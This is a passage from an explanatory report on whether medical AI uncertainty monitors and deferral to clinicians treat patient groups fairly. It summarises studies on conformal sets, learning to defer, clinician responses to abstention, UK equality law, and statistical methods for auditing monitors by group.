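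### Equal coverage and human decisions

Equal coverage could still be worth its drawbacks if it led to fairer decisions. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested this in randomised trials with 600 paid online participants. The tasks were to identify a person's occupation from a photograph shown for one second, to identify an occupation from a short biography, and to recognise the emotion in a voice recording. Some participants received no help. Others saw prediction sets with a shared cut-off, sets with a separate cut-off for each group, or sets from a third method that targets an average set size.

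For each group of people in the photographs, texts or recordings, the researchers compared the odds of a correct answer with and without the sets. They then divided the most-helped group's improvement by the least-helped group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal benefit.

| Task and groups | Coverage gap, shared → separate | Gap in average set size, shared → separate | Ratio of benefits, shared → separate |
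|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, age | 11.4 → 2.6 points | 0.75 → 3.16 labels | 1.26 → 1.51 |
| Biographies, gender | 2.7 → 0.0 | 0.03 → 0.43 | 1.12 → 1.33 |
| Voices, gender | 3.9 → 0.6 | 0.07 → 0.71 | 1.01 → 1.28 |

In all three tasks, equalising coverage made the benefit less equal. The sets raised the odds of recognising an emotion by 34% for women's voices and 36% for men's with the shared cut-off, but by 43% and 12% with separate cut-offs. In the photograph task, separate cut-offs lowered the odds of a correct answer for older people by 9% compared with no help, although the difference was not statistically significant.

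Cresswell and colleagues attribute this to set size. A shared cut-off tends to give too little coverage to the group that is harder to classify. Raising that group's coverage without changing the model or the misfit score requires adding labels to its sets, and larger sets help people less. The researchers therefore recommend equalising average set size, or how often each group receives a single-label set.

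The biography task in their own data is an exception. The third method gave men and women sets of almost the same average size (a difference of 0.01 labels), but it multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 1.91 for women and 1.42 for men. The ratio of those two multipliers, 1.34, was slightly worse than with separate cut-offs, so equal set sizes do not guarantee equal benefit.

*Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used language models in place of human participants, which made it possible to compare five conformal methods on four datasets. On every dataset, methods with smaller coverage gaps tended to have less equal benefits, while methods with smaller set-size gaps tended to have more equal ones. The paper recommends grouping labels of similar difficulty and calibrating each cluster separately, with the same cut-offs for all demographic groups. On all three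 of the original tasks, shared and separate cut-offs ranked in the same order with language models as with people, but the effect sizes differed greatly. For voices, separate cut-offs gave an excess benefit of 28% with people and 79% with models.

We cannot tell from these experiments what a monitor should equalise. Participants answered every question themselves, so a larger set gave them less help, but a doctor using a monitored system may look only at the deferred cases. With two diagnoses and no empty sets, average set size is one plus the deferral rate, so equalising set size across groups would also equalise deferral rates. Group B could then get fewer reviews and have more unnoticed errors.

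### Equality for which patients?

Any of these targets can hold for a group as a whole and fail for patients within it. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calibrated prediction sets separately for men and women on a collection of biographies. Within a single occupation, coverage still differed between the sexes by as much as 16.1 percentage points. Shifting the misfit scores within each occupation before calibrating by sex reduced the largest gap to 9.0 points. Coverage fell by at most about one point for any group that had started ahead. Since a group's overall coverage stays fixed, a gain in one occupation requires a loss in another, which limits how much the method can narrow the gaps.

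In medicine, the true diagnosis could replace occupation. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage among people with the same true outcome, and finds that this is generally incompatible with equal coverage for whole groups. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true diagnosis for 80% of sick patients and 95% of healthy ones in every group. Overall coverage is then 90.5% in a group where 30% are sick and 93.5% in one where 10% are. To equalise overall coverage, a hospital would have to give patients with the same diagnosis different coverage depending on their group.

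Case mix can also reverse a comparison. A monitor might defer a smaller share of patients from B than from A among both easy and hard cases, but a larger share from B overall because B has a higher proportion of hard cases. Gao and colleagues found such reversals in set sizes. When they compared men and women at different levels of education in US survey data from 2018, they found 69 strong reversals, and none remained after they reweighted the two groups to have similar profiles.

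### The case for each target

When missed-error rates are equal, the monitor is equally likely to catch a wrong prediction for a patient in either group. These rates don't penalize the monitor for the classifier's errors, so they are a sensible basis for comparing monitors. False alarms need to be checked too, because a monitor can catch every error in a group by flagging everyone in it. Even with equal missed-error rates, the error rate among accepted predictions is about twice as high for B's patients as for A's.

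Equal accepted error means that an unflagged diagnosis is equally likely to be wrong in each group. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar argument for calibration: if the same score means different things in two groups, the person using it has a reason to treat the groups differently. A doctor who knew that unflagged results were wrong 10% of the time in B and 4.7% in A would have good reason to distrust the ones from B. The drawback is that equalizing accepted error requires more reviews, especially to close the last part of the gap. In the example, lowering B's accepted error from 6.2% to 4.7% raises its deferral rate from 36% to 45%.

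Arguments about equal deferral depend on whether review is a benefit or a burden. According to Tasar, review may protect patients from the classifier's errors, but it can also mean a longer wait for a specialist and more exposure to the reviewer's biases. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstaining can amplify disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Withholding predictions also does not by itself make a system fair. In *FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark outside medicine, abstaining lowered overall error, but the methods that never abstained scored best on five of six fairness measures.

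A hospital can choose the deferral rate for each group. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a method that fixes these rates in advance, either equal across groups or higher for disadvantaged ones. A higher rate for one group seems easier to defend when the classifier makes more errors in that group, because equal rates would give it fewer reviews per error. Lu and colleagues, who studied skin photographs, similarly caution that strict statistical parity may harm patients when disease rates differ between groups.

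For diagnosis, the strongest case is for prioritizing the error rate among accepted predictions, because nobody is likely to check those errors. But a hospital with limited staff may do better to cap this rate for every group than to require exact equality, and to treat deferral as a burden and report it by group too. Improving the classifier brings all the targets closer together. If retraining cut B's error rate from 20% to 12% and Monitor 1 kept the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would defer 16% of B's patients instead of 20%, and the error rate among B's accepted predictions would fall from 10% to 5.7%.

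## What happens to the patients whose cases are flagged?

A flag helps a patient only if the reviewer does better than the classifier would have. The error rates in the earlier examples cover only accepted predictions, so they leave out clinicians' mistakes on flagged cases. Those mistakes can change which groups benefit from a monitor.

Per 1,000 patients, Monitor 1 from the earlier examples flags 150 cases in group A, of which 60 are real classifier errors, and 200 in group B, of which 120 are real errors. It accepts another 40 errors in A and 80 in B. The next table adds the reviewer's own errors to these.

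| Reviewer's error rate on flagged cases (A, B) | Final error rate, all patients (A, B) | Difference, B minus A |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no review | 10%, 20% | 10 points |
| 0%, 0% | 4%, 8% | 4 points |
| 20%, 20% | 7%, 12% | 5 points |
| 20%, 50% | 7%, 18% | 11 points |
| 20%, 65% | 7%, 21% | 14 points |

If the reviewer gets half of B's flagged cases wrong, the gap between A and B ends up wider than it was with no monitor, even though the monitor works equally well in both groups. If the reviewer gets 65% wrong, patients in B would be better off without the reviews. Reviews help a group only if the reviewer's error rate on flagged cases is lower than the classifier's, which is 40% in A and 60% in B. A reviewer can therefore be much less accurate for B than for A and still help patients in B.

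### Deferring to whoever is better

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to take the reviewer's accuracy into account. A conventional abstaining model pays a fixed penalty γ for each case it passes on, so it minimises the average of

(1 − *s*) · *L*(model) + *s* · γ,

where *s* is 1 if the model passes the case on and 0 if it predicts, and *L*(model) is the loss from its prediction. In *learning to defer*, the loss from the human's decision on that case replaces the fixed penalty:

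(1 − *s*) · *L*(model) + *s* · *L*(human).

Madras and his co-authors prove that the two approaches are equivalent if the human's loss is the same for every case. A hospital that uses a fixed penalty therefore acts as if its clinicians serve all patients equally well.

One example is a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. It would normally pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The same reasoning applies to patient groups. If the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about each of two patients, and the doctor has a 10% chance of being wrong about the patient in group A and a 40% chance for the patient in group B, the model should defer the first case and decide the second. When doctors are more biased against a group than the model is, deferring less often for that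 group can be fairer, even though it makes deferral rates unequal.

A confidence threshold cannot make this distinction because it treats two patients with the same score alike. When the simulated reviewer's accuracy varied between groups, Madras and colleagues needed a deferral rule that also used the person's other recorded characteristics.

Their experiments are now mainly of historical interest because they used neural networks, given one extra piece of information, in place of human reviewers. The datasets were COMPAS and Heritage Health. The task in Heritage Health was to predict an index of how many other illnesses a patient has. The researchers simulated a biased reviewer by training a network to have unequal error rates between groups, and an inconsistent one by reversing 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients.

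When the reviewer was biased, the model learned to defer at different rates for the two groups, which partly offset the bias. When the reviewer was inconsistent, the model deferred more often where the reviewer was reliable. The best combinations of model and reviewer were more accurate than either alone, and the most accurate ones also did best for their worst-served subgroup.

Training a model to decide when to defer to clinicians is harder in a hospital because the developer needs to know how often clinicians are wrong about each kind of patient. If the reference labels come from the same clinicians, the labels will hide their mistakes, and the model will learn to defer to them in the cases they get wrong.

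### Several models and a limited number of clinicians

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, April 2026) introduced PecMan, a system with one classifier for each patient group. A gating network uses the image to select which classifiers to use and whether to ask a clinician, and another network combines the answers. The hospital limits clinicians' workload by setting a minimum share of cases for the AI to handle. PecMan requires each patient's group only during training.

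The researchers tested PecMan on four public datasets. They measured performance by AUC, then lowered the score according to how much AUC differed between groups. The table gives this equity-scaled score, averaged over every division of work between AI and clinicians. Fair L2D is learning to defer with a fairness penalty.

| Dataset | Images | Groups | Accuracy of simulated clinicians | Fair L2D | PecMan |
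|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 9,948 | Sex | 98% | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| CMMD (mammograms) | 5,152 | Age 55 and under, over 55 | 92%, 98% | 88.6 | 89.7 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | About 223,000 | Sex | 95% | 91.5 | 93.5 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | About 371,000 | White, non-White | 95% | 90.8 | 92.2 |

PecMan had a higher equity-scaled score than all eight other methods on every dataset. However, this score can rise because overall performance improves, even if the groups don't become more equal. On MIMIC-CXR, the adjustment for group differences lowered PecMan's score by 0.8 points and Fair L2D's by only 0.1. It lowered both scores by about 0.4 on the skin lesions, and on the mammograms it lowered PecMan's by 3.2 and Fair L2D's by 3.4. PecMan's advantage therefore seems to come mostly from better overall performance.

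The simulated clinicians also make the results hard to apply to hospitals. On three of the four datasets they were equally accurate for both groups, so only the mammogram dataset tested what happens when clinicians are less accurate for one group. Their errors were random, so they did as well on difficult images as on easy ones, whereas real clinicians probably find many of the flagged cases difficult too. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation leaves out clinicians' biases and their reactions to the AI.

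### How clinicians react when the AI abstains

Simulations like these assume that a clinician who receives a flagged case decides as if there were no AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption in a preregistered study of 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine written cases drawn from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were contributing, and chose treatments.

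Clinicians assessed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned them to see either all of the AI's predictions or a version that withheld some. When a prediction about one disease was withheld, the clinician saw the message "the model defers to you" alongside the predictions about the other diseases. Before starting, clinicians assigned to this version had to confirm they understood that a withheld prediction didn't indicate whether the patient had the disease.

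The table covers only the predictions that the AI would withhold, nearly all of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diseases missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diseases wrongly diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

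The diagnosis and treatment figures come from different versions of the paper, whose estimates of treatment accuracy differ by two or three points.

Diagnostic accuracy, the study's primary outcome, fell by 10 points when clinicians saw wrong AI predictions and almost recovered when the AI abstained instead. But the recovery came entirely from fewer false positives. Compared with having no AI, clinicians whose AI abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments, though only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. They missed about as many treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions.

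Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken an abstention as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that they understood what it meant. The predictions still on display may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. In the comparison with no AI, the cases without AI always came first, so some of the change could reflect fatigue or practice. The researchers randomised whether predictions were shown or withheld, so that comparison does not have this problem.

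The researchers, not a monitor, chose which predictions to withhold. Using the known diagnoses, they withheld every wrong prediction and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total. This is equivalent to using a monitor that misses no errors, so the study measures how people respond to abstention under unusually favourable conditions.

The study did not analyze results by patient group, but it divided the clinicians by role and by experience with AI. Abstention raised the rate of missed treatments by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. But those who had used one were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test these differences formally.

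A group whose cases the monitor flags more often would probably have more of these missed treatments, though the study did not test this. Suppose abstention raises the missed-treatment rate by 11 points in both groups, as it did overall, and the monitor flags sick patients as often as healthy ones. Monitor 1 defers 15% of cases in group A and 20% in group B, so compared with using no AI, abstention would add about 1.7 missed treatments per 100 needed in group A and 2.2 in group B. With the stricter threshold that equalises the error rate among accepted predictions, the monitor defers 45% of group B, and the figure for that group rises to about 5. Deferral could still be better than letting the classifier's mistakes stand, but a hospital that uses extra reviews to protect a group also makes that group's care depend more on how clinicians react to abstentions.

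The mix of flagged cases may also affect reviewers. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where about 3% of the training images showed a pneumothorax. When the methods deferred about 10% of all images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a pneumothorax. A reviewer would therefore see the disease far more often among the flagged images than in the hospital's ordinary work.

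The researchers then had 226 members of the public sort 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Participants recognised 79% of the smooth galaxies when these made up one tenth of the images, 72% when they made up half, and 62% when they made up nine tenths. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that long runs of the same answer made people doubt their own judgement. If clinicians reacted the same way, they might miss more disease when most flagged patients were sick. But earlier research, including work on breast screening, found that people tend to miss whatever is rare, so the direction of the effect in a hospital is uncertain. The experiment also varied the mix of images and did not compare groups of people.

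### Should the monitor withhold the prediction or add a warning?

A monitor can show a doubtful prediction with a warning instead of hiding it, and *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that this is the safer choice under the UK's Equality Act 2010. The paper analyses consumer credit and the risk of reoffending, not medicine.

The main legal risk is indirect discrimination. A rule that applies to everybody can be unlawful if it puts people who share a protected characteristic, such as sex or race, at a particular disadvantage. The organisation can defend the rule by showing it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A threshold for withholding uncertain predictions is such a rule because it can send more members of an under-represented group through a slower and less consistent process.

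Reducing errors is a legitimate aim, but the organisation would also have to explain why it did not choose a less discriminatory alternative, such as recalibrating the model, setting thresholds by group or adding a warning. Its position would be weaker if the extra uncertainty came from poor calibration that it could have corrected. Direct discrimination, which has almost no defence, is less likely to apply because uncertainty depends on many things besides a person's group.

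A warning keeps everybody in the same process and preserves whatever information the prediction contains, so it is easier to justify as proportionate. But a warning could still lead to unfair decisions. For example, a lender might see a favourable but uncertain prediction and reject the applicant anyway, out of prejudice or distrust of the model. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage.

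Public bodies also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that the software was biased. The duty starts at procurement, so a public body that does not ask a supplier about calibration within groups is unlikely to meet it. The same reasoning would presumably apply to an NHS hospital that buys a monitor.

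The preference for warnings may not carry over to medicine. A judge considering whether someone will reoffend cannot observe the outcome, but a clinician can often examine the patient or order another test, so a separate review may be a benefit instead of a disadvantage. Jabbour et al. also found that clinicians diagnosed more accurately when the AI withheld wrong predictions than when it showed them. However, the predictions shown carried no warning, so the study did not compare withholding with warning.

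Whether to withhold flagged predictions may also depend on how many of them are wrong. About nine in ten were wrong in the clinician study, but with Monitor 1 the share is 40% in group A and 60% in group B, so withholding them would also hide many correct predictions. Seeing correct predictions raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy from 80% to 85%. Suppose accuracy would have stayed at 80% if the AI had withheld those predictions. Showing a correct prediction then raises accuracy by 5 points and showing a wrong one lowers it by 8, so withholding is better only if more than about 38% of flagged predictions are wrong. On this rough estimate, withholding would make almost no difference to accuracy on group A's flagged cases and would raise it by about 3 points on group B's. A hospital could therefore have a medical reason to withhold group B's flagged predictions and a legal reason to show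 them.

### Uncertainty as a pretext

The discussion so far assumes that the organisation wants the monitor to work. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Confidential Guardian* that an institution could deliberately make its model appear uncertain about people it would prefer not to serve. Their example is a lender that puts unwanted applicants through a burdensome review instead of rejecting them, which is less likely to attract a regulator's attention. The model's predictions could remain correct, so checking its accuracy would not expose this. If the test data included enough of the people affected, a calibration check could reveal that the model was right about them more often than its stated confidence implied.

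## How can a monitor be audited for unequal error rates?

To audit a monitor, a hospital needs to know each test patient's group, the classifier's prediction, the monitor's score and the true diagnosis. It can then count, for each group, how many of the classifier's errors the monitor caught and how many correct predictions it flagged. Because errors are rare, a hospital can test thousands of patients and still have too few errors from a small group to tell whether the monitor is biased or the difference is due to chance.

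### Decisions to make before the test

The hospital should first freeze the classifier, the monitor and the threshold, and write down which groups and measures it will compare. Otherwise it can keep adjusting them until the gap happens to look small. In their comparison of confidence scores, Sahoo and colleagues settled every choice on the Waterbirds validation images before running the test images, then used the same settings on NICO++. They also disclose that an earlier version had already run once on the Waterbirds test images. A hospital that has seen some of its test results should disclose that too.

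An auditor can set the threshold without knowing any diagnoses. To accept 80% of predictions, Sahoo and colleagues set it at the score that 80% of a separate calibration set met or exceeded. That threshold accepted a slightly different share of new images (81.9% in one test), so an audit should report both the target acceptance rate and the rate it achieved.

An audit needs to cover more groups than race and sex. *KAISEN* also covers age and 12 social factors, such as insurance, income and housing, and specifies three intersections of groups in advance. Clinical groups matter as well. For a chest X-ray classifier, patients with an effusion and no drain should be reported separately. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, prediction bands with a 90% target contained the true value for 90.6% of men but only 83% of patients with more severe dementia. The average shortfall across demographic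 groups was zero, even though coverage was about 5 points too low for patients aged 80 or over and up to 9 points too low for those with little education. An audit that averages its results across groups would miss both shortfalls.

The hospital also has to define an error, which is easy for a yes-or-no diagnosis but harder when the model predicts a number with an interval around it. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) found that the interval's width predicted large errors in the single best estimate fairly well (AUC 0.72), but predicted whether the interval missed the true value worse than chance (AUC 0.38). A monitor that withholds wide intervals can therefore look useful under one definition and harmful under the other.

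### What to report for each group

For each group, the audit should report the classifier's error rate, the monitor's missed-error and false-alarm rates, the deferral rate, the error rate among accepted predictions, and calibration. It should also report these separately for positive and negative predictions, because a wrong "no disease" and a wrong "disease" harm patients differently.

The next table shows why by breaking down the results of Monitor 1, which catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of correct predictions in both groups. In this made-up breakdown, the classifier gives 200 positive and 800 negative predictions in each group of 1,000 patients.

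| Group and prediction | Classifier's error rate | Missed-error rate | False-alarm rate | Deferred | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all | 10.0% | 40% | 10% | 15.0% | 4.7% |
| B, all | 20.0% | 40% | 10% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| A, positive | 25.0% | 40% | 10% | 22.5% | 12.9% |
| B, positive | 25.0% | 10% | 10% | 30.0% | 3.6% |
| A, negative | 6.3% | 40% | 10% | 13.1% | 2.9% |
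| B, negative | 18.8% | 50% | 10% | 17.5% | 11.4% |

Across all predictions, the monitor has the same error rates in groups A and B. But it misses half of the wrong negative predictions in B, against 40% in A, and this is offset in the overall rates because it catches nearly all of the wrong positive predictions in B. An unflagged "no disease" prediction is wrong about four times as often in B as in A.

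The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus accuracy within the group. Unlike expected calibration error, this difference is not biased upwards by chance in small groups. But overconfidence about some patients can cancel out underconfidence about others, so if a group has enough cases, auditors should also calculate the difference separately for high-confidence and low-confidence predictions.

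The hospital should then repeat the calculations at other thresholds to check whether its conclusion depends on the threshold it uses. The results at the threshold in use describe what patients will experience. Sahoo and colleagues chose target acceptance rates of 70%, 80% and 90% in advance, which is a reasonable approach to copy.

### Comparing the monitor with a reference

The raw figures do not show how well the monitor could have done, so an auditor can compare it with a group-agnostic reference, which accepts as many correct and wrong predictions as the real monitor but ignores group. The reference's error rates can be calculated from the counts. Monitor 2, from the first set of examples, misses 20 of A's 100 errors and 140 of B's 200, or 53% of all errors. The reference would miss 53% in each group. Among B's accepted predictions, the error rate would be 12.9% with the reference, compared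 with 16.3% with the real monitor. In A, it would be 6.2%, compared with 2.4%.

If a developer claims that a new score is fairer, a second useful reference is a monitor that accepts some predictions at random. Suppose the new score halves Monitor 1's acceptance gap, from 5 points to 2.5. The hospital could achieve the same by ignoring the monitor for a random half of patients and accepting 82.5% of their predictions at random. This would raise the error rate among all accepted predictions from 7.3% to 11.1%. The new score is worth using only if its error rate among accepted predictions is below 11.1%.

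The noise test from Sahoo and colleagues, mentioned earlier, works in a similar way. They convert each original score to a rank between 0 and 1 and mix it with a random number:

new score = (1 − λ) × rank + λ × random number.

When λ is 0, the monitor is unchanged, and when λ is 1, it accepts predictions at random. The researchers try 11 values of λ, with 20 random draws each, and record the average acceptance gap and overall error rate. An alternative score is *noise-dominated* if some mixture is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

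On NICO++, the maximum logit was noise-dominated for OpenAI CLIP, because the original score was better on both measures even without added noise. For the other two models, the maximum logit narrowed the gap, but its error rate was within 0.4 points of what adding noise to the original score would have given for the same narrowing. Judged by the gap alone, those two results would have counted as improvements in fairness.

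### A check that needs no diagnoses

The hospital can calculate acceptance rates without knowing the true diagnosis, so it can compare groups using every patient it has scored. The *group-versus-rest AUC* (AUROC in many papers) summarises this comparison over all thresholds. It is the probability *r*, defined earlier, that a member of the group outscores a non-member, so 0.5 means neither tends to score higher.

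The earlier formula for a group's average shortfall in acceptance is (1 − π)(½ − *r*), where π is the group's share of patients. To derive it, let *y* be the share of the group accepted at some threshold and *x* the share of everyone else accepted. As the threshold falls, both rise from 0 to 1, and the curve of *y* against *x* has area *r* beneath it. The average of *x* − *y* along the curve is therefore ½ − *r*. The overall acceptance rate, π*y* + (1 − π)*x*, exceeds the group's own rate by (1 − π)(*x* − *y*), which averages to (1 − π)(½ − *r*).

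It matters whether a score ranks a group higher or lower. Across many scores and models, Sahoo and colleagues found that the acceptance gap closely followed how far a score pushed a group down the ranking, with rank correlations of 0.88 on Waterbirds and 0.92 on NICO++. The gap was less closely related to how well the score identified a group when direction was ignored (0.61 and 0.65).

A group with more errors ought to have lower confidence, so an AUC below 0.5 is not by itself evidence of bias. Once the hospital has diagnoses, it can repeat the calculation separately for correct and wrong predictions. Among correct predictions, an AUC below 0.5 means that the group has a higher rate of false alarms than other patients. Among wrong predictions, an AUC above 0.5 means that the monitor misses a larger share of the group's errors than of other patients' errors. Both results are averages over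 thresholds, so they can differ from the result at the threshold in use.

### How many patients does an audit need?

The sample size for a missed-error rate is the number of errors, not the number of patients. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of 1,000 patients, the hospital has 50 errors. A measured missed-error rate of 40% then has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points either way. The false-alarm rate is much more precise because it uses the 950 correct predictions. A rate of 10% has a margin of about 2 points.

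Comparing two groups takes more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between missed-error rates of 40% and 55%, at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital needs about 170 errors from each group. With a 5% error rate, that means 3,400 patients per group. If one group makes up a tenth of patients and the hospital samples at random, it needs 34,000 patients in total. Sampling each group separately reduces the total to 6,800. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2026) puts the time needed to label a medical image at 2 to 15 minutes, so labelling 6,800 images would still take about 230 to 1,700 hours.

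Hospitals that build their own second-stage monitor face a similar problem earlier. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* that a clinical prediction model may need considerably more data to be reliable for subgroups and individuals than for the population as a whole.

Every rate in the audit needs a confidence interval, but the textbook formula works poorly for small groups. If a monitor catches all 10 of a group's known errors, the textbook 95% interval for the missed-error rate runs from 0% to 0%. The Wilson interval, which Sahoo and colleagues use for each group's error rate, runs from 0% to 28%. They also withhold a group's error rate if the monitor accepted fewer than 25 of the group's images. A hospital that does the same should record the result as unknown, because readers can easily mistake a blank cell for a finding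 of no problem.

The hospital can compare two monitors with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test patients at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. Sahoo and colleagues drew 2,000 samples, kept each group at its original size, and scored both monitors on each sample. Using the same samples usually narrows the interval for the difference between the monitors, because both are scored on the same easy and difficult cases.

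If some patients have several images, the hospital should resample patients rather than images. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* demonstrates this by shuffling race labels among patients, so that any difference between groups was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent still found a significant difference in the false-positive rate 52% of the time. Resampling patients reduced this to the expected 5%.

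Chance also creates a gap whenever an audit compares the best group with the worst. If four groups each have 50 errors and the monitor's true miss rate is 40% in every group, the highest and lowest measured rates will still differ by about 14 percentage points on average. The hospital should compare the observed gap with the gap expected by chance and correct for the number of comparisons it makes. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), which looks for patient groups in which clinical models disagree, similarly recommends reporting statistical power and adjusting for multiple tests instead of relying on point estimates alone.

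### Getting more from a few labels

Most hospitals have far more scans than confirmed diagnoses. Infairness, the method that Gao and Gronsbell propose, uses both. Within each group, it first uses the labelled patients to learn how likely the disease is, given the classifier's score and other recorded facts such as age. It then estimates this probability, *m*, for every unlabelled patient. The group's sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom the classifier calls positive, is

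Σ *D* × *m* / Σ *m*,

where *D* is 1 if the classifier's answer is positive and 0 if it is negative, and both sums run over the group's unlabelled patients.

Even if the estimated probabilities are not exactly right, the result approaches the truth as the number of labels grows, provided the model that produces them includes the classifier's score and its yes-or-no answer as inputs. An older method, beta calibration, relies on a fixed formula and lacks this protection. In one simulation, its 95% intervals contained the true gap in sensitivity only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% with 1,000, because the additional labels narrowed the intervals around a wrong estimate.

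Gao and Gronsbell tested Infairness on a classifier that detects an enlarged heart in CheXpert X-rays, using 500 labelled and 64,740 unlabelled images, with one image per patient. Compared with using the labels alone, the method reduced the variance of the estimated sensitivity gap between women and men by 61%, giving about the same precision as 1,280 labels would. For the gap in false-positive rates, the reported efficiency of 1.97 implies a reduction of about 49%, although the paper reports 56.3%. The Infairness estimates suggested that sensitivity might differ by sex.

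A hospital could apply the same method to a monitor by replacing "the patient has the disease" with "the classifier is wrong" and "positive" with "flagged". Sensitivity is then the share of errors the monitor flags. Gao and Gronsbell did not test this, and the gain might be smaller. They show algebraically that when the score carries no information about the outcome, the variance of a sensitivity estimate falls only by a fraction equal to the outcome's frequency, or 5% if the classifier is wrong in 5% of cases. Any further gain depends on how well the score and the other facts predict errors, so the method would help least with the confident errors that matter most. The labelled patients must also be a random sample, either overall or within each group, unless the hospital corrects for how it chose them.

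Liang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiasing Fairness Evaluation of Radiology AI Model*, suggest another approach for small groups. They tested two networks that predict heart disease from lung-screening scans, using 371 scans from Black patients and more than 12,000 from White patients. To see how much accuracy could vary in so small a sample, they repeatedly drew 371 scans from White patients and calculated the accuracy each time. One network was 77.6% accurate for Black patients and averaged 84.6% in the White samples, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The other was 82.5% accurate for Black patients and averaged 85.1% in the White samples. A conventional test had found this second gap significant, but the new comparison did not (*p* = 0.076).

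That doesn't prove the second network is fair. When Liang and colleagues compared whole ROC curves instead of accuracy, they again found evidence that it worked less well for Black patients. Because they resampled scans, and many patients had several, the real uncertainty is probably larger than they estimated.

### Is the ranking wrong, or only the threshold?

If the audit finds a difference, the next step is to find out whether the monitor ranks predictions badly in one group or the shared threshold suits that group less well. In the table, the monitor behaves like Monitor 1 on group A, with normally distributed scores. Group B might differ from A in two ways. In the first, B's scores are half a standard deviation higher than A's for both right and wrong predictions. In the second, the scores of right and wrong predictions are closer together in B than in A.

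| | AUC for telling wrong predictions from right ones | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | False-alarm rate if B's threshold moves to catch 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.86 | 60% | 10% | – |
| B, higher scores | 0.86 | 40% | 4% | 10% |
| B, weaker ranking | 0.76 | 39% | 10% | 23% |

The monitor catches about 40% of B's errors in both versions. In the version where B's scores are higher, a separate threshold for B solves the problem completely. In the version where the monitor ranks B's errors less accurately, a separate threshold more than doubles the false alarms, so the hospital needs a better monitor. The audit should therefore include this AUC for each group. Fewer false alarms together with more missed errors suggest a threshold problem.

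*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* applied this test to 133 diagnostic classifiers built on 13 public image networks. When the researchers pooled patients from all hospitals, 40 of the 117 chest X-ray classifiers showed the race differences in AUC mentioned earlier. Within each of the two hospitals that recorded race, no classifier's AUC differed significantly by race. The pooled differences could come from differences between the hospitals, since all the Hispanic test patients came from one and most of the Asian patients from the other.

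The false-positive rate differed by race within hospitals, in 107 of the 117 classifiers at one hospital and 54 at the other. The typical gap was 12 extra false positives per 100 healthy X-rays at the first and 6 at the second. Groups with fewer false positives also tended to have more missed disease. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical classifier wrongly called 13% of Hispanic patients' healthy X-rays positive, compared with 28% for White patients. It also missed 50% of disease in Hispanic patients, compared with 30% in White patients.

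Changing the networks' training did little to narrow the gap in false positives. The median gap was 9.6 points for networks trained on racially balanced data and 9.3 for an untrained network with random weights. The researchers therefore advise examining the threshold before retraining, although they did not test separate thresholds.

This may not be a general rule for monitors, because the study tested diagnoses and not confidence scores. Ranking problems also occur, since the AUC differed by age in 64 of the 117 classifiers within hospitals. The lack of a significant race difference in AUC is weak evidence of equality, because at the first hospital a difference typically had to exceed about 0.08 to be significant.

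### Wrong labels

Even a few wrong reference labels can badly distort a missed-error rate. Suppose the classifier is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, and the monitor catches 60% of those errors and flags 10% of correct predictions. If 3% of the reference labels are wrong at random, about 28 correct predictions will look like errors, and the monitor will accept about 90% of them. The measured missed-error rate rises from 40% to 58%. The monitor will therefore seem to miss more errors in a group with less reliable labels, even if it works equally well for every group.

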